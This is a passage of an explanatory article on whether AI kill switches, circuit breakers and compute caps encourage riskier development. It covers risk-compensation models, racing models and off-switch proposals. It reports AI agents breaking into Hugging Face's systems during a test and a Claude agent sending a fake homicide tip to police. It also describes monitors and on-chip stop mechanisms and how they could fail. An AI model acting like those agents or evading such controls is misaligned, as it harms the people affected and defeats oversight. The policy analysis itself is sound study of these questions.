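# Do kill switches and compute caps encourage riskier AI development?

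## What narrow safeguards are and how they could raise risk

A narrow safeguard on artificial intelligence (AI) acts at one point and leaves the rest of development unchanged. Examples include kill switches, which shut a model down in an emergency, and compute caps, which limit the computing power a company may use to train a model. Broader rules, such as licensing or compulsory testing, govern how companies build and release their systems. Critics say narrow safeguards may make AI more dangerous because developers who trust them tend to take more risks.

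In 2026 the debate focused on kill switches. During a cybersecurity test in July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that one of its Claude agents had sent a fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Members of Congress from both parties proposed laws that would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. Many responses were sceptical. Bill Gates called a switch "not enough" and asked for continuous automated monitoring. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, an opinion piece, warned that a stop button should reassure people only if it halts the right activity in every service the AI has touched.

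MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Representative Ted Lieu, who sponsored the House bill, presented it as a targeted measure that would neither dictate how companies build models nor prevent their development. At the same event, he and Representative Brett Guthrie both backed a kill switch and ruled out slowing AI down. Supporters could see this position as a precaution that requires little sacrifice, while critics could see it as permission to carry on as before.

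### Kill switches

A kill switch is any technical means or legal power to stop an AI system from running or to cut off its users. People use the term loosely. *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, a newspaper explainer, applies it to any guardrail that could disrupt unwanted action by an agent. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers have left it unclear who would trigger a kill switch and what it would shut down. Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish between the operator's own ability to stop a system, a government's power to order a stop, and a stopping mechanism built into chips or data centres.

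The simplest kill switch is the operator's. Whoever deployed an agent can stop it by cutting off its computing power, Nicolas Papernot, a computer-security researcher at the University of Toronto, said in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* If the company controls the servers, it may only have to pull a cable, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation said in *What even is an AI kill switch?* Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a more elaborate procedure that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face breach. An AI monitor reads an agent's written reasoning and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous, and the staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that lets its user halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the passwords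 and permissions that the agent needs.

All of this assumes that the person who notices the problem can reach the control. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent overheats an internet-connected oven while the only person at home is a child with no account. Stopping the system is also not always enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that some tasks, such as driving, must pass to a backup system when the main one stops.

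A government usually uses its legal power to stop an AI system by ordering the operator to do it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to maintain the ability to stop their systems. A separate subsection would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it after a serious incident. Officials could not stop a system directly, and a company that did not carry out the order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

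A halt built into hardware would not need the operator's cooperation when the stop happens. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across each AI chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. To raise the allowance, the block generates a random number and sends it to an authorising body, which signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to the allowance. Each authorised operation then subtracts one, and at zero the block stops the circuitry it controls. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of a current high-end chip, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip.

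The design is a dead man's switch, which stops the chip if permission to continue doesn't arrive. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that the design doesn't rely on a stop signal because the chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the signal.

These chips are not yet ready for this use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says on-chip metering still requires research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years before enough chips have it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists cutting a data centre's main and backup power as a cruder way to shut down a whole site. Outsiders could confirm the shutdown from the site's power draw, but any unrelated computing in the building would also stop. Hardware controls can also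 slow AI workloads without stopping them. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, slowed AI workloads by up to 80% in simulations by restricting parts of a chip's memory system, with little effect on the rest of the chip.

### Compute limits

"Compute" is the field's word for processing power, and developers measure the amount that goes into training a model in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the floating-point format that computers use for fractions. The totals are hard to picture. A chip that performed 10^15 operations every second would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand such chips, running at full speed, would get there in under twelve days. (FLOP per second is a rate, and describes the hardware; FLOP alone is a total, and describes the training run.)

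As Ansari explains, regulators target compute because they can detect it, deny people access to it and measure it. Large training runs need buildings full of machines and a lot of electricity, and governments can control who buys the chips. Algorithms and finished models are harder to control.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose model passes it must assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, but may continue training. Lieu's bill sets its threshold in dollars, covering only systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing.

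A compute cap is a limit on the amount of computing power a developer may use. Caps have so far only been proposed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a finite allowance of FLOP. Once a chip had used up its allowance, it would shut off or slow severely until an outside authority granted more. This is close to Petrie's off-switch, and an authority could use the same counter as a kill switch by refusing to renew any licences, or as a cap by refusing to renew them past a fixed total for any training run. Even a strict cap is narrow because it limits only one input. A developer could still find more efficient algorithms, or give a model of permitted size access to more systems.

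### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically halts or blocks activity when a set condition is met. The name comes from electrical wiring by way of stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices fall too fast. In AI, the term has two different meanings.

One narrow safeguard is to train a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it starts to resemble the patterns that precede a harmful answer, which prevents the model from producing that answer. This happens inside the model as it generates text, so it doesn't require an outside monitor.

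The other meaning is an automatic halt on agents that are already running. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes such breakers for markets where many agents trade with one another. Monitors would watch for warning signs, such as a sudden jump in transactions between agents or one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. The breakers might first limit how often particular agents can act and, as a last step, pause all non-essential activity. The system would resume only after someone had diagnosed the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

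Unlike an ordinary kill switch, this second sort of circuit breaker works without anyone deciding to use it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule falls somewhere between the two because a person can prevent the pause, but only with a reason.

### Four routes to more risk

*Moral hazard* is taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. For example, a driver with full damage cover on a rental car squeezes it into a parking space he would never try with his own. If a government department has the power to order a shutdown, an AI developer may come to treat runaway agents as the department's job, and may hope that a court will reduce the damages it owes if the order comes late. Outsiders would bear much of the loss from a large AI accident in any case, so a safeguard adds to moral hazard only if it shifts still more of the loss onto them. Moral hazard would show up as risk-taking that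 rises where law or contract takes losses off the developer, and falls when liability returns. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Vermeer makes the related point that operators who are not liable for failing to pull the switch have little rational reason ever to do so. This shows how strongly liability affects whether a switch gets used, but it does not show that having one makes anyone build something riskier.

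*Risk compensation* is taking more risk because a protection has made the activity safer, as when a driver with better brakes follows the car in front more closely. It can happen even when no losses are transferred to others. The developer is again the main actor, along with the businesses that use its agents. Suppose a switch halves the chance of a serious accident in each deployment. If deployments then rise by half, the expected number of accidents still falls by a quarter. If deployments double, the number is unchanged, and if they more than double, it rises. If risk compensation were happening, we would expect developers to give agents wider permissions or cut testing short soon after installing a safeguard, and to cite the safeguard as the reason. Some people in the industry predict a mild version and welcome it. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* argues that a mandatory switch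 would probably increase the use of AI in the long run, and quotes a security executive's view that the right safeguards raise confidence. This is a forecast from someone who sells security products, and wider use is harmful overall only if it adds more risk than the safeguard removes.

*False assurance* is believing that a safeguard protects more than it does. For example, a family might leave candles burning because they don't know the smoke alarm's battery is dead. Developers, governments and customers can all make this mistake. The Gulf News piece describes a business that stops an agent after it has sent a payment instruction to another system. The dashboard shows no further activity, but the payment still goes through. A law can also create false assurance. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover a case like Hugging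 Face's, because it counts only incidents outside structured testing and that breach began in an internal evaluation. Researchers could test for false assurance by comparing what people say their safeguard can do with what it does in a drill, then checking whether those people become more careful after a failure. Few organisations could make this comparison. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals that ITPro cites, 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

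The last way narrow safeguards could raise risk is through government. *Regulatory substitution* is adopting a narrow safeguard in place of broader rules that would otherwise have been adopted, much as a town council might put up a warning sign at a dangerous junction instead of rebuilding it. Developers may lobby for the narrow safeguard, but lawmakers make the choice. If substitution were happening, we would expect broader bills to stall or shrink after a narrow one passed, and legislators to cite the narrow one as the reason. It is hard to establish that the broader rules would otherwise have been adopted. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a sweeping proposal to ban superintelligence and require government approval before companies release advanced models, which might fail with or without a kill-switch law. Backing the narrow measure also doesn't prove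 that a lawmaker has given up on broader rules, since Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing and auditing.

Only false assurance requires the safeguard to be weaker than people believe. A kill switch that worked every time could still produce moral hazard, risk compensation and regulatory substitution. It might well produce more risk compensation than a poor switch, because developers would have better reason to relax. Drills and honest labelling therefore address false assurance but little else. A failed test also doesn't by itself show that a switch has made anyone reckless, because someone must first have relied on it.

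People take one of three positions on these controls. The first is that narrow safeguards encourage risk, because developers and lawmakers become less cautious when they are in place. The second is that an emergency stop or a compute limit is still worth having, because its effect on behaviour is small or preventable and without one there would be nothing to use in a crisis. The third is that mandating such controls is a mistake regardless of how they affect caution, because the mandate causes other harms, such as driving customers to foreign AI systems or switching off AI that defends against cyberattacks.

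## The case that narrow safeguards encourage riskier development

The strongest argument that narrow safeguards encourage risk applies even to a developer that knows how dangerous its systems are and would lose everything in a catastrophe. According to this argument, better protection leads the developer to build something so much more dangerous that a catastrophe becomes more likely than before. Three theoretical works explain how this could happen. One studies a single laboratory, another compares AI development to a doomed climb, and the third examines two firms racing each other. None of them specifically addresses kill switches or compute caps, so applying them to these controls takes some inference.

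### Safety as a discount on capability

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell (2024) models a laboratory that chooses C, an index of how capable its AI is and how widely the AI is deployed. The laboratory makes this choice after seeing how much safety work, S, outsiders have done. The AI is safe with probability e^(−C/S) and otherwise causes an existential catastrophe, so more capability lowers the chance of survival and more safety work raises it. The laboratory values catastrophe at zero and survival at C + k, where k is the value it places on life without AI. If k is positive, the laboratory would rather have no AI than be wiped out by one.

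The laboratory wants to maximise its expected payoff, e^(−C/S) × (C + k). Per unit of added capability, the payoff C + k grows at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k), and the chance of survival e^(−C/S) falls at a proportional rate of 1/S. These rates are equal when C + k = S, so the laboratory picks C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k.

When k is 1, more safety work makes everyone less safe. If S, the amount of safety work, is also 1, the laboratory picks C = 0, the most capable system that carries no risk, and survival is certain. If S rises to 2, the laboratory picks C = 1 and the chance of survival falls to 0.61. If S rises to 4, it picks C = 3 and the chance falls to 0.47.

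A working kill switch would count as an increase in S. One that halved the danger at every level of capability would have the same effect as doubling S from 2 to 4. If the laboratory left its capability at 1, the switch would raise the chance of survival from 0.61 to 0.78. But the laboratory triples its capability instead, so the chance drops to 0.47.

The laboratory is better off by its own standards, since its expected payoff has risen from 1.21 to 1.89. Trammell compares safety work to a farming technology that makes carrots cheaper. A shopper may then buy fewer potatoes, if she thinks carrots are a good enough substitute. The laboratory is similarly choosing between capability and survival, and doubling S would let it have twice the capability at the same risk. But the balance requires C + k to double, and since k stays the same, C has to more than double, which raises the risk.

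Whether safety work improves the chance of survival depends on k. If k is zero, the laboratory exactly doubles its capability and the chance of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. If k is negative, meaning the laboratory thinks life without AI is worse than extinction, safety work improves the odds. Trammell thinks k is usually positive, in which case safety work backfires. A laboratory with a positive k has more to lose, so the danger was holding it back, and safety work gives it a reason to be less cautious.

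The same effect occurs with aeroplanes, so it isn't just a quirk of the algebra. Trammell notes that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, no one would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Few people would conclude that making aeroplanes safer was a mistake. Similarly, someone who shared the developer's values exactly would be glad of a kill switch even if it lowered the chance of survival. That lower chance is a reason to regret the switch only for people who value the gains from AI less, relative to survival, than the developer does.

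### How a cap differs from a switch

The argument so far assumes that the laboratory can always gain by pushing capability higher, which Trammell regards as unrealistic. An airline that flew as recklessly as it liked could offer passengers little more than a slightly cheaper ticket, so once flying had become common, further safety work mostly made it safer. If something holds capability below a ceiling, the laboratory can raise capability in response to better safety only until it reaches that ceiling.

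The table keeps k at 1 and compares a laboratory that can choose any level of capability with one that cannot go above 2.

| Safety work, S | Capability without a ceiling | Chance of survival | Capability with a ceiling of 2 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.51 | 2 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 2 | 0.82 |

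With the ceiling in place, the chance of survival falls until S reaches 3 and then recovers. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, list four problems that could make work on aligning AI with human intentions counterproductive. According to Trammell, they call risk compensation in AI "the dangerous valley problem". The right-hand side of the table shows such a valley. A little safety can be worse than none because it can persuade someone to build a system that is still unsafe.

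A ceiling of 1 would stop the decline at 0.61, and any safety work beyond S = 2 would then only help. A ceiling of 5 would make a difference only at the last level of S in the table, because at the other levels the laboratory would stay below 5 anyway.

In this model, a kill switch makes each level of capability safer, which gives the developer a reason to go higher. A binding cap prevents the developer from going higher, and any safety work done under it keeps its full value. Trammell makes a similar suggestion when he mentions policies that raise S and cap C. It would follow that a kill switch is safer with a cap than without one, and that critics who object to both for the same reason are confusing two controls with opposite effects on capability.

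C measures what a developer gets out of its AI, including how widely it deploys it. In practice, a cap on training compute limits C only to the extent that compute determines capability. A developer that has reached the cap could still respond to a new kill switch by giving its agents more permissions or serving more customers. A compute threshold like the one in the European Union's AI Act sets no ceiling, so in Trammell's terms it is closer to an increase in S.

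The model also leaves out one way a safeguard can achieve less than expected. In a fuller version, the laboratory does its own safety work and may do less of it when outsiders do more. Trammell calls this crowding out and sets it aside to keep the example simple. A developer might, for instance, cut back its own testing because a government department could now order a shutdown.

### Overrating the switch

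The laboratory in these examples knows exactly how much the safety work has achieved. Trammell also considers a laboratory that believes twice as much safety work has been done as actually has, so it picks C = 2S − k. With S at 2 and k at 1, it builds to a capability of 3 instead of 1, which lowers the chance of survival from 0.61 to 0.22.

False assurance can also do damage in a much simpler setting. Suppose a developer accepts a 1% chance of disaster from a product. It then installs a switch that it believes will stop 90% of disasters, and expands until it believes the risk is back at 1%. This requires ten times as much underlying risk, or 10%. If the switch stops only half of all disasters, the true risk is 5%, five times what it was before the developer installed the switch.

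More generally, true risk is multiplied by the share of disasters the switch lets through, divided by the share people think it lets through. Here, risk rises fivefold (0.5/0.1). If people believed the switch stopped 60% of disasters, risk would rise by a quarter (0.5/0.4). If they believed it stopped 99%, risk would rise fiftyfold (0.5/0.01), as long as the initial risk was low enough that the result stayed below 100%. Most of the increase comes from the last few percentage points of exaggeration, which is a good reason to distrust a vendor who promises near-perfect shutdown.

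The calculation assumes full compensation, meaning that the developer keeps expanding until it believes its risk is back to the original level. A more cautious developer might only double its underlying risk after installing the same switch, which would leave the true risk at 1%. If it changed nothing, the true risk would fall to 0.5%. Even a poor switch therefore reduces the true risk if the developer takes on little extra risk in response.

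Organisations may struggle to notice when they are overrating a safeguard. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare AI companies with the organisations behind the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX. They argue that organisations can follow every safety process and still produce a catastrophe, and that existing AI safety measures may therefore protect less than they appear to. Because these three cases were chosen for ending in disaster, they can't show how often this happens, but they do suggest that a completed checklist is poor evidence for the 90% in the example.

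### The doomed climber

Trammell's laboratory changes its behaviour because of the safeguard. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) offer an argument that works even if nobody becomes less careful. They present it as a puzzle in which the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe.

A rock climber has started up a cliff, and you are certain she will fall. At four feet, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. You should not give it to her, because it will only let her climb higher before she falls, and the fall may then kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

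The version about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you should expect the world to be.
3. AI will probably be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

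On this argument, we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues apply this only to protection that keeps a growing danger growing, not to safety in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels, and locking your door doesn't produce more powerful burglars.

They consider three kinds of reply. An optimist denies the first premise and says that safety can improve faster than danger grows, so failure isn't inevitable. Someone who favours mitigation accepts that failure is coming but denies that it must be worse if it comes later, because we can limit the damage. A holist objects to judging everything by the first failure. We might learn from it, or AI might do enough good beforehand to be worth the loss. There may also be several disasters, in which case preventing the first is plainly good even though the next one is bigger. Their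 example is a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If you save the village, the first attack will be a larger one, but you should obviously still save it.

Cappelen and colleagues argue, against the optimist, that every safety measure, including physical devices for cutting off power, depends on something fallible. They also think that safety gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, whereas doing damage requires no precision. Even if safety and danger grew at the same pace, chance would sometimes put danger ahead, and the later this happened the worse it would be.

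They respond to the hope of learning from failure by arguing that if chalk makes one climb worse, it will make each later climb worse too. They consider the sum of AI's future benefits and harms too speculative to rely on. In the terrorist case, they reply that nobody can be sure a final catastrophe is coming regardless. They add that preventing small accidents might make it come sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts more money and so develops faster. This last point is the closest they come to saying that safeguards encourage riskier development.

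They count methods for safely interrupting an AI system as mitigation, which would include a kill switch. They object to mitigation in general because it relies on the same fallible people and devices as prevention, and because undoing harm is harder than causing it. They also say it may spread failures out over time, so that some come earlier and others much later. If damage grows with the square of time, for example, a failure certain to happen in year 5 does 25 units of damage. A failure equally likely to happen in year 2 or year 8 has the same average date but does 34 units on average.

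But Cappelen and colleagues make an exception that fits the kill switch rather well. They accept that climbing could be a great idea if the rock had handles fixed to it, which would help the climber go higher but which she could also grab as she fell. A kill switch is like a handle if it would still work during a large accident. If it reliably stops today's agents but would fail against a much more capable system, it is like chalk, because it prevents the small accidents but not the large one.

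Trammell's model and the climbing analogy lead to opposite conclusions about a switch that people know works only on weaker systems. On Trammell's model, such a switch should be less worrying, because it gives a laboratory no new reason to build a stronger system. For Cappelen and colleagues, it is the worst kind of switch. The conclusions differ because Trammell's laboratory stops when the danger is too great, while the climber keeps going until she falls. Which conclusion to act on depends on whether AI developers would stop.

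The weakest premise is the first, that failure is certain. If failure is only likely, a safeguard can do good by making it less likely, and we have to weigh that against the greater damage a later failure would do. Suppose that without a kill switch, a failure is certain and will kill 100,000 people. With one, AI develops further and any failure will kill 200,000. The switch still saves lives on average if it brings the chance of ever having that failure below one half. Cappelen and colleagues would answer that the possible damage has no limit, so the chance of failure would have to shrink towards zero. But they concede in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, their argument holds only until AI is advanced enough that a failure might reach it. Anyone who thinks AI can already kill everyone, or soon will be able to, therefore has little reason to think safeguards would make a failure much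 worse.

The argument is much weaker against caps than against kill switches. A cap that holds makes the third premise false because it stops AI from becoming more powerful before it fails. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen and colleagues mention hardware restrictions as a policy that might follow from their conclusion. A LessWrong commenter who had skimmed the paper complained that it overlooks the main safety measure people are asking for, which is to pause or halt development. That is a fair complaint about the title, but it doesn't answer the argument against safeguards that let AI become more powerful before it fails.

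### Two firms deciding whether to race

A developer with rivals has another reason to hurry. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from zero to a top speed of one. Safety knowledge improves at a constant speed, g, which is slower than the top speed. If the more advanced firm goes above the level that safety knowledge can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. At or below that level, there is no such risk.

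Each firm can race by developing at top speed, or both can pace themselves by advancing exactly as fast as safety does. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Profits therefore grow at α − β when both race and at only g(α − β) when both pace themselves, but no disaster can happen if they pace themselves. If the risk above the safety level is a constant λ per unit of time, racing together pays better whenever λ is less than the growth lost by pacing, (1 − g)(α − β).

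Fudenberg and Koh find that permanent pacing can't last below that value, because either firm would gain by breaking away. Above a second, higher value, (1 − g)α, constant racing can't last, because a leading firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Between the two values, permanent pacing and constant racing can each last, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

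With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two values are 0.5 and 1. If the risk of disaster is 1.2, firms that start level with safety can pace themselves indefinitely and never have a disaster. A kill switch that stops two-thirds of disasters lowers the risk to 0.4, and both firms then race. Their chance of a disaster over one unit of time rises from zero to 33%. If the switch stopped only half of disasters, the risk would be 0.6, and the firms could either pace themselves or race.

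Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss kill switches, so applying their analysis to them is an inference, and it depends on what we assume a switch changes. They also find that faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms then give up less growth by keeping up with safety. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the two values would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and firms facing a risk of 0.6 would no longer settle into constant racing. So a safeguard encourages racing if it makes outrunning safety less dangerous, but discourages racing if it speeds up safety research. A kill switch looks more like the first kind. If it only raised the safe level of capability once, by a fixed amount, firms would advance to the new level and then face the same choice as before.

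Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that develops a model internally can build a lead before its rival sees the model and responds. In the middle range of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if this period of secrecy is short enough. A kill-switch law that required companies to show outsiders their internal systems might therefore do some good through the disclosure, even while the switch itself did harm.

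Another model gives a less alarming result. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three competing laboratories divide their compute between capability research, safety research and customers. In the main scenario, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, without limiting its speed, lowers this to 53.6%, while a common limit on compute for capability research lowers it to 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from another group's worked example, so the figures are useful only for comparing policies. The paper therefore supports a milder criticism of narrow safeguards, which is that they help, but governments may settle for them when a limit on capability research would help far more.

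### What the models assume, and the replies

In the models of Trammell and of Fudenberg and Koh, safeguards backfire only if developers were already holding back. Trammell illustrates this with heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol because far fewer people dare to use it. If heroin became exactly as safe as alcohol, it would probably be more popular and kill more people. When people already do nearly everything they would do if there were no danger, a safeguard can't make them much less cautious.

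One commenter on Trammell's essay doubted that AI developers show much "meaningful restraint", and thought they might never do so. If the world is already developing AI at nearly full speed, the commenter argued, developers won't offset safety work by taking more risk, so the work is simply good. A participant in the LessWrong discussion, who granted that his own alignment proposals were open to the climbing argument, made a similar point about people rushing in headlong. The racing model supports this point. If the risk is already 0.4 and both firms are racing, a switch that halves the risk can't make them go any faster, so the chance of disaster over one unit of time falls from 33% to 18%.

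Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time but expected more of it as the possible gains and dangers grew. He also expects compensation to be incomplete in most cases, partly because developers take time to respond, and says he doesn't know how large the effect is in AI. Fudenberg and Koh report that by September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies had endorsed slowing development so that safety could catch up. If those executives mean it, the argument against kill switches becomes stronger, because there would be some restraint for kill switches to weaken.

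People under competitive pressure may respond to danger less than the models suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid better, but it carried a private risk. Participants often chose it even when that risk could reach 90%, and they chose it more often when they were behind. If a risk that large doesn't deter people, reducing it with a safeguard would increase their risk-taking less than the models suggest. However, the participants were playing a game and did not risk losing a real company.

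The commenter who doubted that developers were holding back also argued, in reply to Trammell, that much safety work helps everyone reach a similar view of how large the risks are. This makes it less likely that one unusually confident developer will press ahead alone. A public shutdown drill might have that effect, particularly if it failed, but a switch that nobody tests would not.

For kill switches, the most important assumption in Trammell's model is that better safety makes the laboratory more likely to enjoy its product. But a kill switch may save everyone else while ending the product, which leaves the laboratory with k instead of C + k. Accounting for this changes the model's answer. With S at 2, k at 1 and a switch that turns half of all catastrophes into shutdowns, the laboratory raises its capability from 1 to only 1.5. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 0.61 to 0.74.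 It would have reached 0.80 if the laboratory hadn't responded, so the laboratory's compensation removes about a third of the benefit.

The effect can still reverse. With S at 1, the laboratory in the original model built nothing dangerous and survival was certain. The same switch now leads it to build to a capability of 0.5, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 0.80.

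## The case that shutdown powers and compute limits are worth having

Defenders of shutdown powers think companies are already building dangerous systems and nobody could stop all of them at once. Trammell's most cautious laboratory, by contrast, built nothing dangerous until it had a kill switch.

### Building an off switch before deciding to use it

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the most detailed version of this case. It argues that AI is on course for catastrophe, quite possibly human extinction. Barnett and Scher want a worldwide halt to the most advanced work, perhaps for decades, but accept that there isn't enough political support for one. They therefore mainly ask for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt dangerous AI development and deployment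 everywhere. A legitimate authority, such as the US government or the UN Security Council, would decide whether to use it.

An off switch would need an authority that knows where the chips are, has the legal power to order a stop, and can check that everyone has obeyed. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian MPs that building one doesn't mean shutting down all AI development, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

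Barnett and Scher want the switch built before there is agreement on a halt, partly because governments can support it without sharing their view of the danger. Building it doesn't commit anyone to using it, and the monitoring involved would also help guard against misuse, including by terrorists.

The other reason is that these controls could be harder to set up later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposal warns that the infrastructure could take years to build, and that controlling AI through its chips will become much less promising if the supply chain expands first. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, cite forecasts that the computing power available for AI will grow a hundredfold by 2030. An authority that started tracking chips then would have far more to find.

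In June 2026 the US Commerce Department decided that the guardrails on Anthropic's two most powerful models were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. It issued an export-control directive, and the models went offline. Representative Ted Lieu, who sponsored the kill-switch bill in the House, objects in *AI is already too powerful* (2026) that the government improvised with a trade instrument that had no defined risk thresholds and no options between inaction and a shutdown with worldwide effects. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. But the government did get the models offline, so the episode is better evidence for a graduated procedure than for the claim that officials would be helpless without a kill-switch law.

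*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) proposes a "symmetric international off-switch", a shared way for the United States, Britain, China and other countries to quickly deactivate AI systems worldwide. With the switch already in place, nobody would have to work out how to contain a rogue AI while the problem was getting worse. Symmetry presumably matters because a country that stopped alone would fear losing ground to its rivals.

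An emergency stop also doesn't require anyone to predict the cause of the emergency. The same order could shut down a model that is helping someone design a weapon or one that is breaking into other companies' computers. A safety test, by contrast, usually catches only the problems its designers thought to look for.

This reasoning fails if people notice the emergency too late or if stopping the AI would do too much harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that shutting down an AI that helps run power grids or the financial system might do enormous damage. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore keep AI out of settings where shutting it down would be extremely harmful, so their switch depends on a separate rule about deployment. They also describe a scenario in which a model passes its company's safety tests and users gradually trust it with more power and less supervision,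 until stopping it is no longer practical. The tests in this scenario create the false assurance that critics expect from a kill switch.

Barnett and Scher have no detailed design for the off switch, and they don't know how widely powerful models could spread before it became useless. They agree with the critics that emergency measures alone are insufficient, and they say governments should respond to a near-disaster with lasting changes instead of "shallow, local patches". Their off switch is a broad system of control, so their case for it does little to support a law that only requires each company to be able to shut down its own models.

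### Records that other rules need

An authority can't order a stop without knowing what is running and where, so building an off switch also produces information that other rules could use. Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures that might help to halt or restrict AI, and consider which ones each of five plans would need. One plan stops the production of new AI chips, for example, while another relies on countries threatening to sabotage each other's projects. All five require substantial control over computing power, through chip tracking, monitoring of data centres or restrictions on manufacturing. Governments could therefore start building that control before choosing a plan.

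Some of these measures need no new technology. Barnett and colleagues rate tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and requiring companies to report what their models can do as ready to implement. They give their lowest rating, which means no working prototype exists yet, to chips that verify their own location or enforce limits on their own use.

Hendrycks and colleagues make the same argument about their international switch. The switch would require "know-your-customer" systems, in which companies that rent out computing power check who is renting it, and these would help with other risks too. Lieu's bill would also require incident reports and the preservation of forensic evidence, according to a press release from his office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A regulator writing a testing law could use both to see how earlier failures happened.

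But not every switch needs such records. A company can be able to cut the power to its own servers without giving the government any information about anyone else's chips. A government could also demand the records without requiring a switch. The argument therefore works only for switches that depend on outside monitoring, or where lawmakers would refuse to require monitoring on its own.

The records could also be misused. The 35 measures include tracking key researchers and monitoring their computers. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after someone has built it would be far more intrusive. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium even under their own plan. They hope to limit that risk with a treaty that binds several countries equally and that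 those countries enforce together.

### Limiting the dangerous quantity itself

A compute cap applies before anything has gone wrong. Miotti (2025) argues for one in *Taking control*, a set of proposals originally written for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. In his view, the risk of extinction comes mainly from building ever larger and more autonomous systems, which takes huge amounts of expensive hardware. Limiting that hardware would restrain the few dangerous projects and leave most AI work alone.

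Miotti proposes two global limits. A new international consortium called MAGIC would enforce them and run the world's only project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

| Computing power used to develop the system | What a company may do |
|---|---|
| Below the "danger threshold" | Proceed as usual, with no regulation by MAGIC |
| Between the two thresholds | Proceed only if it convinces a MAGIC-certified regulator that the risk of extinction is acceptably low |
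| Above the "moratorium threshold" | Nothing, because only MAGIC may develop such systems |

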